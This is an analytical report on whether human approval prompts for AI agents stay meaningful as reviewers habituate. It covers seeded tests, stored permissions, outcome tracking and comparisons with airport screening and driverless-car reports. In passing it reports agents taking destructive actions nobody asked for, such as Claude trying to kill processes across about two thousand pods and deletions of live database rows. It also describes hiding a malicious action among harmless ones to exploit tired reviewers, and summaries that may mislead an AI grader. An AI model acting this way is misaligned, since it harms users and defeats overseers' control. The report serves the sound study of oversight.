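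The forty seeded requests also made up a larger share of what reviewers saw in June (6.6%) than in January (3.2%), because June had only 570 real requests. People usually catch more when dangers are more common, so if the real requests contained about the same share of dangers in both months, this should have helped the June reviewers.

June's seeded requests might have been harder. The operator can prevent this by writing all 80 before January and assigning them to the two months at random. The mix of dangers also matters, because reviewers in the simulated day refused only 12% of unrequested calls to an airport but 79% of public posts about the user's travels. If June's set had more phone calls, the same reviewers would look careless.

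Some reviewers will read a seeded request and still be unable to recognise the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 31 user reports of prompts that didn't explain an action's effects. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Before using a seeded request, the operator should show it to an expert who has plenty of time but only the information in the prompt. If the expert can't tell that the request is dangerous, the prompt needs fixing, and a reviewer's failure to refuse it is not evidence of habitual approval.

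### Reviewers who learn to spot the tests

Airports have long used seeded tests. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes new American scanners that would randomly insert fake guns and other threats into baggage images and record how staff responded. Many airports now measure performance this way, and EU rules require extra training for staff who score too low.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) checks whether these scores predict how staff handle real objects. The study used 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the fictional threats did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly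 50% higher odds of passing.

This is good evidence that seeded tests can distinguish better reviewers from worse ones. But screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the fictional threats. Reviewers may likewise catch a larger share of seeded requests than of real dangers, so the seeded catch rate is more reliable for comparing months than for estimating how many harmful actions got through.

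Comparing individual reviewers takes far more tests. Reliability is the share of the variance in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. If one test has reliability r, then n tests have reliability

nr / [1 + (n − 1)r]

At the airport, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took about 100 tests per screener, which implies r is about 0.023. Five tests would have a reliability of only 0.10. If the reviewers in the invented deployment differ about as much as airport screeners do, roughly 90% of the variance in their scores is noise. The operator can tell that the group is catching less, but not which of the eight reviewers stopped reading.

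Baggage screeners sometimes recognise a test because it looks artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images. The screeners judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that staff might start looking for the flaws instead of the weapons. A test request to erase a company's database, planted while the agent is correcting a spelling mistake, would have the same weakness.

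Familiarity can raise scores too. Buser and colleagues found that the hit rate at the airport rose over the four years, but they couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from seeing the same threats again. An operator can check for this by mixing old and new seeded requests of similar difficulty. If reviewers refuse 18 of 20 old ones but only 10 of 20 new ones, they have probably learned to recognise the old ones. The operator can also include harmless requests written in the same style, because a reviewer who refuses those as well may be reacting to the style.

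Reviewers' recognising tests can't explain the fall in the invented deployment, since that would have raised June's catch rate. But tests can also create a bad habit. Buser and colleagues note that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contained no fictional threat. A reviewer who refuses a request and gets no message about a test might similarly conclude that the request was fine and approve it the second time.

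### Response times and approval by risk

Claude Code's telemetry records how long each prompt waits for an answer, so an operator can look for careless approval without running any tests. Speed alone is an uncertain sign, so the better question is whether reviewers take longer over requests that are longer or riskier. Here is how the invented deployment might look:

| Invented median response time | January | June |
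|---|---:|---:|
| Routine, about 10 words | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Routine, about 60 words | 8 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Consequential, about 10 words | 7 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Consequential, about 60 words | 21 seconds | 4 seconds |

In January, reviewers spent more time on long requests and on risky ones. By June, they spent nearly the same time on every request. At four words a second, a 60-word request takes 15 seconds to read, so a reviewer who approves one in four seconds has not read all of it. Reviewers may not need to read all of a request they have seen many times before, so the operator should repeat the comparison using only requests that are new to the reviewer.

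Long response times are harder to interpret because the recorded wait includes breaks such as lunch. Using medians reduces this problem, but a reviewer who always switches to another window before answering would still seem to be considering requests carefully. Even time spent reading doesn't guarantee a good decision. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the chronological log took a median of 38.6 seconds and those with the best prompt took 33.2, yet the slower group caught no more bad requests.

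A team can also compare approval rates across levels of risk. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If reviewers do this, they should usually refuse a larger share of risky requests than of routine ones.

| Invented approvals | January | June |
|---|---:|---:|
| Routine requests | 392 of 400 (98%) | 252 of 270 (93%) |
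| Consequential requests | 704 of 800 (88%) | 278 of 300 (93%) |
| All requests | 1,096 of 1,200 (91%) | 530 of 570 (93%) |

The overall approval rate has hardly moved, but reviewers no longer treat routine and consequential requests differently. Random refusals could produce this pattern, but so could an agent that now proposes better consequential actions and worse routine ones. The operator should read some of the refused requests to help tell which happened. If reviewers refused harmless test commands for no apparent reason, random clicking is the more likely explanation.

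Reviewers don't necessarily approve less freely when they get fewer prompts. In the simulated day, people who set standing rules in advance received an average of 10.9 prompts and approved 67% of the bad requests they saw, while people who reviewed every action received an average of 18 and approved 40%. The groups aren't fully comparable, because people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, which left the more permissive people to answer.

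### A second review of real requests

Seeded requests measure how reviewers respond to dangers the operator thought of. To find out how reviewers handle the agent's real requests, the operator can have a second person judge a sample of them without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. The sample should mix approved and refused requests in random order, because a second reviewer who knew that a colleague had approved every request might defer to those decisions or look too hard for mistakes.

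Suppose the operator of the invented deployment sends 212 of June's 530 approved requests and all 40 refused ones for a second review. The second reviewer would have refused 8 of the 212, which suggests 20 mistakes among all 530. Of the 40 refused requests, the second reviewer agrees with 16 refusals and considers the other 24 acceptable. The operator can now estimate all three unknowns in the formula for the approval rate:

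- bad requests: (16 + 20) / 570 = 6.3%
- catch rate: 16 / 36 = 44%
- wrongful refusals: 24 / (570 − 36) = 4.5%

The catch rate estimated from the sample is close to the 45% from the seeded requests. If it had been much lower, the operator would suspect that reviewers recognised the tests or that the tests were too easy. The estimate is rough. Finding 8 mistakes in the sample is consistent with about 12 to 33 mistakes among all the approvals, so the catch rate could be anywhere between 33% and 57%.

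This method works only if the second reviewer does better than the first. Someone who reads the same uninformative prompt in the same hurry will miss the same dangers, and the catch rate will look too high. The second reviewer should therefore have more time and a record of what the action actually affects, but should not know whether it later caused harm, because hindsight makes a reasonable approval look careless. Reviewing all 252 requests at five minutes each would take 21 hours, so the method is limited to samples.

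### Experienced users who interrupt instead of approving

All these measures rely on people supervising an agent by answering its requests, but Anthropic's study of agent autonomy suggests that many experienced users don't. Experienced users approve everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often (around 9% of turns, compared with 5%).

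Users may still be watching an agent after its approval requests disappear. Their interruptions are evidence of attention, because a user who had stopped looking would have no reason to interrupt. But many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. When Anthropic sorted users' reasons for interrupting Claude, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Other reasons were that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%) and that users already had enough help to continue alone (7%).

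We also can't tell from the figures whether the people who approve everything are the same people who interrupt. Some experienced users could be watching closely while others have walked away from the screen. An operator can check by comparing how often new and experienced users interrupt fully automatic sessions when doing similar tasks.

Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way, because people can test the result before releasing it. Interrupting the agent is less useful for payments and messages, which may go through before anyone reacts.

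Seeded requests would miss users who have turned off approval prompts, so the operator needs a different test for them. In a fully automatic session, the software could display a message that the agent is about to delete a backup folder, wait one minute and delete nothing. The share of users who interrupt within that minute would be a catch rate for people who watch the agent instead of approving its actions.

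## How past approvals change later requests

When a tired reviewer saves a rule, the request rate falls. If someone then reads the lower rate as a sign that the agents have earned trust, careless approvals can lead to even looser rules.

### From a habitual yes to a lower rate

Suppose the invented agents ask in March to run a script that cleans up customer records. A reviewer who has stopped reading requests allows it four times, then chooses "don't ask again" the fifth time. The software saves a rule, so the script runs without a prompt through June. A manager sees that requests have fallen and that nobody has refused the script, decides the agents have earned more trust, and loosens another rule.

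The manager's evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody can refuse a request the agent never makes. If a later version of the script deletes the wrong records, its approval history will still show no refusals.

Even the five approvals say little about whether the script was safe. If b is again the share of requests that a person should refuse and h the catch rate, the chance of five approvals in a row is (1 − bh)⁵, assuming that reviewers never refuse by mistake and that each decision is independent. Here is that chance for the catch rates that seeded requests gave in the invented deployment, 85% in January and 45% in June:

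| Share that a person should refuse | Five approvals in a row, January reviewers | Five approvals in a row, June reviewers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 92% | 96% |
| 10% | 64% | 79% |
| 50% | 6% | 28% |

The choice of reviewer hardly matters for mostly harmless requests. But the June reviewers are more than four times as likely to approve five requests of the most dangerous kind in a row, so careless reviewers create a disproportionate share of the worst rules.

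A stored answer can also cover more than the reviewer saw. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a system that merges similar rules to reduce prompts. If a user always allows the agent to read two files, the system can replace those rules with one for the whole project folder. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns that always-allow options "silently widen the trusted surface".

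### Hedwig and the meaning of an approval

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks for approval based on a developer's past decisions. Each decision updates a statistical model that scores proposed actions on 13 features, including the size of the change, earlier approvals and refusals, and the language model's own confidence. In the paper's demonstration, actions that score above 0.90 run silently. Actions between 0.20 and 0.90 also run, but the agent flags them for the developer to inspect afterwards. The agent asks for approval only when an action scores below 0.20.

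Five approvals of changes to a minor file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file in later sessions. If a developer approves at least 90% of requests, Hedwig also infers that they want fewer interruptions and stops asking them to approve low-risk plans. The invented reviewers approved 91% of requests in January and 93% in June, so Hedwig would treat the careful and the careless reviewers alike.

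Hedwig partly protects against this by also learning from corrections, failed tests and signs of how carefully the developer reviews changes. Developers can also set fixed rules that the learned model can't override, and can withdraw trust in one area without erasing the rest.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 changes to a small program, using 20 invented past decisions for a cautious developer and 20 for a permissive one. Hedwig asked the cautious developer for approval six times and the permissive one four times. A language model judged that the cautious developer's rules required four requests and the permissive developer's none. Hedwig made all four. Claude Code, given the cautious rules as written instructions, made two, not counting its built-in permission prompts. The test was a single run with no real users. It could not reveal the feedback loop because the invented developers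 meant every approval they gave.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because developers often change how carefully they review an agent's work. In their survey, 31.8% of practitioners said they stepped back once an agent had performed reliably, and about as many said they had become less careful over time. Both groups would leave a long run of approvals, but only the first group's approvals give a reason to trust the agent. The survey also found that 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, so an approval from a personal project is a poor guide to what an agent may do on a company server. These answers don't show what share of stored approvals were careless.

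Consistent answers may not reflect careful thought either. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) asked 131 Android users about once a day whether they would have allowed a recent, randomly chosen use of their data by an app. A person's first answer about an app and a type of data matched their later answers about 84% of the time. The figure was 93% for people who allowed or refused nearly everything, and 64% for people whose answers depended on the situation. Part of that gap is expected, since anyone who nearly always gives the same answer will be consistent. But the gap also means that a system may be best at predicting the reviewers who think least about each request.

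A system that predicts people's decisions accurately can also copy their mistakes. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicted data-sharing decisions with 85.1% accuracy. When people in the study wrongly believed a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time.

### When learning and habit explain the same fall

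Whether an agent is right to stop asking doesn't depend on how it got permission to stop. For example, a reviewer might approve reading a log file five times without looking, and a careful colleague might have approved it too. The agent is then right to stop asking, even though it relied on approvals given without review. Over a month, some requests may disappear because the agent has learned something and others because a tired reviewer saved a rule.

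Hedwig's demonstration includes both routes. In one session, the agent asked which of two designs to use, and the developer chose one and explained what to preserve. In the next session, the agent didn't ask again because it had the answer. It also read two files without asking, because the developer had earlier chosen to have their approval remembered. The answer about the design gave the agent new information, whereas someone could have given permission to read the files without reading the request.

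Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to separate trust from habit in reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The reviewers were judging finished work rather than approval requests, but the problem is the same. The study covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over those months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

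Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But good code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, so better agents could produce the same pattern. The researchers did not measure code quality directly, and they acknowledge that the agents received updates during the study. The agents may have improved while the reviewers also became less careful.

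### Whether fewer requests restore attention

If too many requests made reviewers careless, a lower rate might make them careful again. Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* partly tests this. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day that included 7 overreaching actions, using three ways of supervising.

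| How people supervised the agent | People | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approved or refused every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Decided only what an automatic reviewer passed on | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The rules directly caused little of this difference, since 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which sent most decisions back to the people who wrote them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, people had approved 133, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. People also approved 24 of the 56 requests to do things they had said, before the test, the assistant should never do.

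The lower number of prompts can't explain this result alone, because the people with an automatic reviewer saw even fewer prompts and blocked more. The difference also can't come only from which people saw prompts, because the blocking rate includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. The groups also differed in when they made decisions and how broad those decisions were. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test that. Yan later added some people to the rule-writing group without random assignment, but the gap was 25.0 points among the 94 people from the original randomised sample.

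A better test of whether fewer prompts help is to compare people who reviewed every action with people who had an automatic reviewer. Both groups saw all seven overreaching actions, but the automatic reviewer removed eight prompts for actions the task required. People blocked slightly less overreach without those eight prompts, though chance could explain the difference. They also spent about 12 seconds per prompt instead of 8, but this doesn't necessarily mean they took more care. If people in both groups spent 16 seconds on each overreaching action and 3 on each required one, the result would be about these averages, because the automatic reviewer removed eight of the quick decisions.

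People in all three groups spent only about two minutes making decisions, so they had little time to get tired. The experiment therefore can't show whether fewer requests would help someone who has been approving them for months.

Turan simulated a reviewer who does get tired. This reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach a certain capacity. Each further review lowers their catch rate by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%:

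catch rate = max(20%, 100% − 2% × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

| Capacity, in reviews | Share of actions sent to review when harm is lowest | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything goes to review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending too few actions to review lets dangerous ones run unseen, but a reviewer who has to check too many gets tired and approves the dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. In the simulation, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and never when it sent 26%.

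Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real people, so the simulation can't confirm that a best share exists in practice. The figures of 64% to 72% also depend on the test set, in which 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The best share is probably much lower for agents that do mostly routine work.

The simulation doesn't include stored approvals. Even if reviewers recover when they get fewer requests, the approval rules they saved while tired will still apply, so reviewers will never see the actions those rules allow.

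### Tracing silent actions to past approvals

An operator can find out how much of a lower request rate is due to careless approvals by tracing actions that ran without a request back to the approvals that allowed them. The log needs to link each action to a saved rule or learned preference, and to the requests the reviewer was answering when that rule or preference was formed. For Claude Code, the operator has to match actions against dated copies of the settings. Hedwig makes this easier by showing how many earlier approvals and refusals it relied on when it reuses permission to read a file.

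A second reviewer then examines the original requests and, separately, judges whether the later silent actions needed a request. Suppose that 320 of June's actions in the invented deployment ran silently because of permissions that reviewers had saved since January:

| Invented counts of silent actions | No request needed | Request needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Second reviewer would have given the original approval | 200 | 20 |
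| Second reviewer would have refused it | 60 | 40 |

Of the 320 silent actions, 100 depended on approvals that a careful reviewer would not have given, so habitual approval contributed to the fall in requests. But 260 of the 320 needed no request. Of the 60 that did, 40 depended on those poor approvals (bottom right), and the operator should cancel the permissions behind them. The other 20 came from sound approvals that the software applied too broadly, so the operator should narrow those rules.

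More than one permission can allow the same action. *AC4A* (2026), which describes an access-control system for agents, notes that removing one permission may not revoke access if another still covers it. An operator should trace an action to every permission that would have allowed it, and attribute it to a careless approval only if none of the other permissions was sound.

Showing reviewers how the agents have used their permissions may also help, for example by telling them that a rule from March has since allowed 140 commands. Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015), in *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, sent 23 phone users daily messages about how often apps had accessed their data. The users had already had a week to adjust their settings, but 95% reassessed their permissions and 58% restricted some of them further. The study had no separate comparison group, and the daily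 reminders may have mattered as much as the numbers.

### Letting permissions expire at random

An operator can also cancel a random half of the stored permissions and see which requests come back. Permissions that cover the same actions should be cancelled together. The prompts should not offer "don't ask again" during the test, because reviewers could use it to restore the cancelled permissions on the first day.

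Suppose that in July the agents make 170 requests for actions covered by the expired half of the permissions, and 10 for actions covered by the other half. The expired permissions had been preventing about 160 requests a month, so all the stored permissions had probably been preventing about 320. Because the expired half was chosen at random, a change in the agents' work is unlikely to explain the difference, provided each half contains enough permissions.

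If reviewers refuse some of the returning requests, the old permissions no longer match what they want. If they approve them all, they may agree with the permissions or still be approving out of habit, so a second reviewer should check a sample.

When stopping the agents would be too disruptive, an operator can use the method of Wijesekera and colleagues and ask reviewers about a few randomly chosen actions after they have run. However, people may answer less carefully when their answers have no effect.

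An operator can also use random expiry to test whether the number of requests affects attention, by expiring permissions for randomly chosen reviewers and comparing their catch rates on seeded requests with those of the other reviewers. The invented deployment has only eight reviewers, so each group would have four. A difference of up to about 46 percentage points could then be due to chance, if each person gets five seeded requests, the catch rate is near 50%, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, as before. Four months of tests would reduce that only to about 40 points, because the answers would still come from the same eight people. A small team would do better to have each reviewer work for a month with the stored permissions and a month without them, in random order, and compare each person's two catch rates.

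## Comparing the rate with what happened afterwards

If the invented agents stopped asking only where a person's review added nothing, the actions they took alone should have gone wrong no more often in June than in January. To check this, the operator has to record how each action turned out. Five kinds of outcome are useful, shown here for an agent that pays suppliers:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
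| Error | The agent pays the wrong amount |
| Reversal | Someone cancels the payment |
| Repeat contact | The supplier writes again about the same invoice |
| Near miss | The bank blocks a payment to a fraudster |
| Incident | The company loses money it can't recover |

Near misses are easiest to count when a safeguard logs them. Anthropic describes an internal near miss in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and auto mode blocked the commands.

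Errors take time to surface, so both months need the same follow-up period. An operator who counts errors on 1 July gives January's five months to come to light and some of June's only a day. These are possible counts with 30 days of follow-up for every action that the agents took without a request:

| Invented outcomes | Routine, January | Routine, June | Consequential, January | Consequential, June |
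|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Actions without a request | 7,600 | 8,730 | 1,200 | 700 |
| Errors | 76 (1.0%) | 87 (1.0%) | 48 (4.0%) | 42 (6.0%) |
| Reversals | 38 (0.5%) | 44 (0.5%) | 24 (2.0%) | 21 (3.0%) |
| Repeat contacts | 152 (2.0%) | 175 (2.0%) | 60 (5.0%) | 49 (7.0%) |
| Near misses | 0 | 0 | 6 (0.5%) | 7 (1.0%) |
| Incidents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The error rate for both types together was 1.4% in each month. The rate on consequential actions rose from 4% to 6%, but the agents did less consequential work in June, so the combined rate stayed the same. The rise is about twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

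Even a real rise in the error rate among actions taken without asking wouldn't prove that the agents should have asked more often. When agents stop asking about borderline actions, those actions join this group and can raise its error rate, even if reviewers used to approve the same mistakes. The operator should therefore also calculate the error rate for all consequential actions, whether or not the agent asked. If that rate hasn't risen, the missing requests probably weren't preventing many errors.

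### What a month without incidents can hide

Neither month had an incident, but that is weak evidence that incidents are rare. As in the audit of 300 routine actions, the highest rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a 5% chance of no incidents. For June's 700 consequential actions, if they are independent, that is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/700) = 0.43%

A useful approximation is 3 divided by the number of actions. At a rate of 0.43%, the agents would cause three incidents a month on average, and a June without any would just have been luck.

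January's 1,200 actions without an incident give a limit of 0.25%. June's limit is higher only because the agents took fewer actions, so the difference isn't evidence that safety declined. A June without incidents doesn't rule out a decline either. If the true rate had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, June would still have had a 25% chance of no incidents. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 actions without an incident, or more than four months at June's pace. Lowering it to 0.01% takes about three and a half years.

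Near misses can help because they are more common than incidents, but only if the relation between the two stays the same. A new safeguard that blocks bad payments will change that relation, because it will add near misses to the log while preventing incidents.

### Three kinds of handover at Alibaba

Outcomes can also show which requests help. Some of the best evidence comes from a customer service experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in August 2024, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. The company randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard questions. The other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which only 5.8% were simple enough for the agent.

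When the agent ran into trouble, a worker took over the chat. This goes further than approving a single action, but it likewise moves a decision from an agent to a person. Monitoring software started some handovers, either because the question was beyond the agent (technical) or because the customer had become frustrated (emotional). Workers could also step in before the software did. The table compares each group with similar chats that people handled from start to finish:

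| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Customers who came back within 7 days | Rating, out of 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical handover | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional handover | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Handover started by the worker | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| No handover | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

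(The paper gives smaller percentages for the longer chats because it reads differences in logarithms as percentages. Its coefficient of 0.408 for emotional handovers means that they took e^0.408, or 1.50, times as long.)

Technical handovers added time but did not reduce quality. After emotional handovers, customers were less happy and more likely to return with the same problem. When workers stepped in themselves, fewer customers seemed to come back, though chance could explain that result. Across all 7,195 handovers, ratings were about 0.23 points lower on average, but that average does not describe any of the three kinds.

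The handover rate is just as uninformative. If Alibaba had made its frustration detector miss half of the emotional cases, handovers would have fallen from 65.0% to 60.7% of the agent's chats, but the agent could have produced the same fall by answering more technical questions.

Timing may explain much of the difference. Emotional handovers tended to come late, after customers had grown more annoyed. After these handovers, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages and took the initiative in 44% of chats, compared with about 10 messages and about 57% of chats after the other handovers. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort when a chat seems beyond saving.

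The company randomised workers, but it could not randomise which customers became frustrated. The researchers matched chats on features such as the topic and the tone of the customer's first message. However, they selected the emotional handovers because the customer became frustrated later, and the matched chats included customers who stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would probably have given a human worker a poor rating too. The emotional handovers and their matches received only 446 ratings combined.

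The randomised comparison provides stronger evidence. Across all chats simple enough for the agent, introducing it lowered ratings by 0.41 points and had no clear effect on repeat contacts. Customers evidently disliked something about the agent that didn't stop it from solving their problems. An operator would need to track both outcomes to see this.

The supervising workers also earned slightly better ratings, by 0.09 points, on the chats they handled themselves, and they switched away from those chats less often. If fewer approval requests let reviewers do their own work better, counting the agent's errors will not measure that benefit.

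To learn from approval requests, an operator should log what caused each one and how far into the task it came. Suppose an agent asks to pay a supplier after promising the money by email. The reviewer can refuse only by breaking the promise. A request before the email would have been more useful, but either would add one to the request count.

### California's disengagement reports

Driverless cars provide the longest public record of machines handing control to people. From 2014, California required companies testing them on public roads to report disengagements every year. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement meant switching off the self-driving mode because the technology had failed or because safety required it. When a safety driver was on board, the driver usually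 had to judge whether safety required switching it off.

Claims Journal (2020) called the disengagement reports the only standardised public measure of autonomous vehicle technology in the United States, but noted that the companies questioned their value. News outlets ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, put Waymo first with 29,945 miles and Cruise second with 28,520. In an earlier ranking by The Robot Report, Nissan came third with 208 miles and Mercedes had about one.

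The California Department of Motor Vehicles states in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that its disengagement reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". A company with cautious safety drivers would report more disengagements than one whose drivers waited to see what the car would do, even if the cars were identical.

Disengagement rates also depended on the routes. A car that needed its driver once every 1,000 miles in a city and once every 20,000 miles on a motorway would average about 1,900 miles per disengagement if half its miles were in the city, and about 6,900 if a tenth were. The Robot Report quotes one explanation for a choice of test roads: "we drive here because by doing so we get better faster". A company that chooses harder roads for this reason may rank lower while its cars improve faster.

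The same doubts apply when one company's figure changes over time. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and treated this as a bad sign. Nuro drove a quarter fewer miles and recorded 244 disengagements, up from 103, so chance can't explain the drop. Worse software could explain it, but so could harder roads, a new type of car or more careful drivers. Distinguishing between these causes would require the same records the operator of the invented deployment needs.

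Companies also didn't have to report disengagements from cars they had deployed commercially, so their best-tested cars dropped out of the statistics as they entered service. The same thing happens when a team moves its most trusted agents into a mode without approval prompts and then calculates the request rate from the remaining sessions.

### What replaced them

In April 2026, California dropped the disengagement reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they had included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The car companies had argued for the change, so it suits them as well as the regulator. But the replacements do come closer to outcomes:

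| New report | What it counts |
|---|---|
| System failures | Malfunctions that make a test driver take over |
| Immobilisations | Driverless cars stuck in a traffic lane until someone drives or retrieves them |
| Hard braking | Sharp slowdowns, during testing, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more |
| Miles travelled | The denominator, for both test cars and deployed cars |

Companies must also report crashes whether their cars are in testing or in commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that police can now cite a company when its car breaks a traffic law, and that some of the new rules take effect in stages.

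Hard braking is a near miss with a physical definition. The car must slow by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. A company can't change the number of hard-braking events by telling its drivers to be more or less cautious. Operators of agents can define near misses similarly, for example as payments recalled within a day or deleted files restored from a backup.

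Self-driving car companies increasingly cite crashes, the outcome that matters most to the public. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's comparison with human drivers. Serious crashes are so rare that such comparisons require an enormous number of miles. The California State Assembly counts seven crashes with serious injuries and two deaths in companies' reports to the federal regulator since 2021. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in under three years of that period.

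Crash rates also leave out some harms. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026), Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue that keeping a car from crashing and keeping its riders safe are separate problems.

### Remote help for driverless cars

A driverless car can ask a remote assistant for help. The assistant looks at what the car's cameras show and gives what *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, calls "guidance, approvals, or clarifications", but usually doesn't steer. A request for this kind of help is much closer to an AI agent's approval request than a disengagement is, but there are no public figures on how often cars make one. Senator Markey asked seven companies for the figures in early 2026, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, and all seven refused to give them.

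According to Gadget Review's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse To Say*, Waymo claimed that improvements had "materially reduced" its cars' requests for help. Readers can't check this claim without knowing the number of requests, the miles driven and what happened afterwards. Requests may have fallen because the cars drive better, because their routes are easier, or because their settings let them proceed with less certainty.

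The companies were more open about how they provide the help. Those that answered reported average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, with an average delay of 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for those in the United States. All the companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A log of requests would record that exchange as a request that a person answered.

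California's new rules set standards for training and licensing remote staff, but the new reports don't fill this gap. If a car stops, gets advice and then drives on by itself, the stop doesn't meet the definition of an immobilisation, so the company doesn't have to report it as one.

### Fewer interventions and more success at Anthropic

Few companies have published both how often people step in and how well the agent's work turns out. Anthropic has done so for its own staff's use of Claude Code. It found that over the same months of 2025, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session and the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

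This is better evidence than the fall alone. If staff had simply stopped paying attention, we wouldn't expect more of the hardest tasks to succeed. But the interventions are averaged over sessions in general, while the success rate covers only the most difficult category, so Claude may have needed less help on easy tasks and just as much on hard ones.

Claude also decided which tasks were hard and which had succeeded. Suppose that 20% of the hardest tasks really succeeded in both August and December. If Claude spotted every failure in August but passed a quarter of them in December, perhaps because the agent's summaries had become more convincing, measured success would double to 40%. If the true rate was 40% in both months, Claude would have had to pass two thirds of the failures in December for measured success to double, which is much less believable. Anthropic doesn't give the starting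 rate.

As with the task labels, the same grader should assess both periods, and someone should check a sample against what happened later, because a session can look successful when it ends and still leave a bug that surfaces two weeks later.

### Harm in flagged sessions

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it compared harm under manual approval and automated review. It used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and again from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

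Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Auto mode removes most requests for human approval, so the result suggests that harm can be lower even when an agent asks far less often. The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests the same, but the comparison of flagged sessions has several weaknesses.

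Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode and the safety system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones. At 6.3%, 63 of those flagged sessions would contain serious harm. If the system flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, 2.4% of them would also be 63, and the two modes would be equally safe. The system might well flag more auto mode sessions if they are longer. If it flagged both modes equally often, the rates of harm across all sessions would differ by the same ratio as the two percentages.

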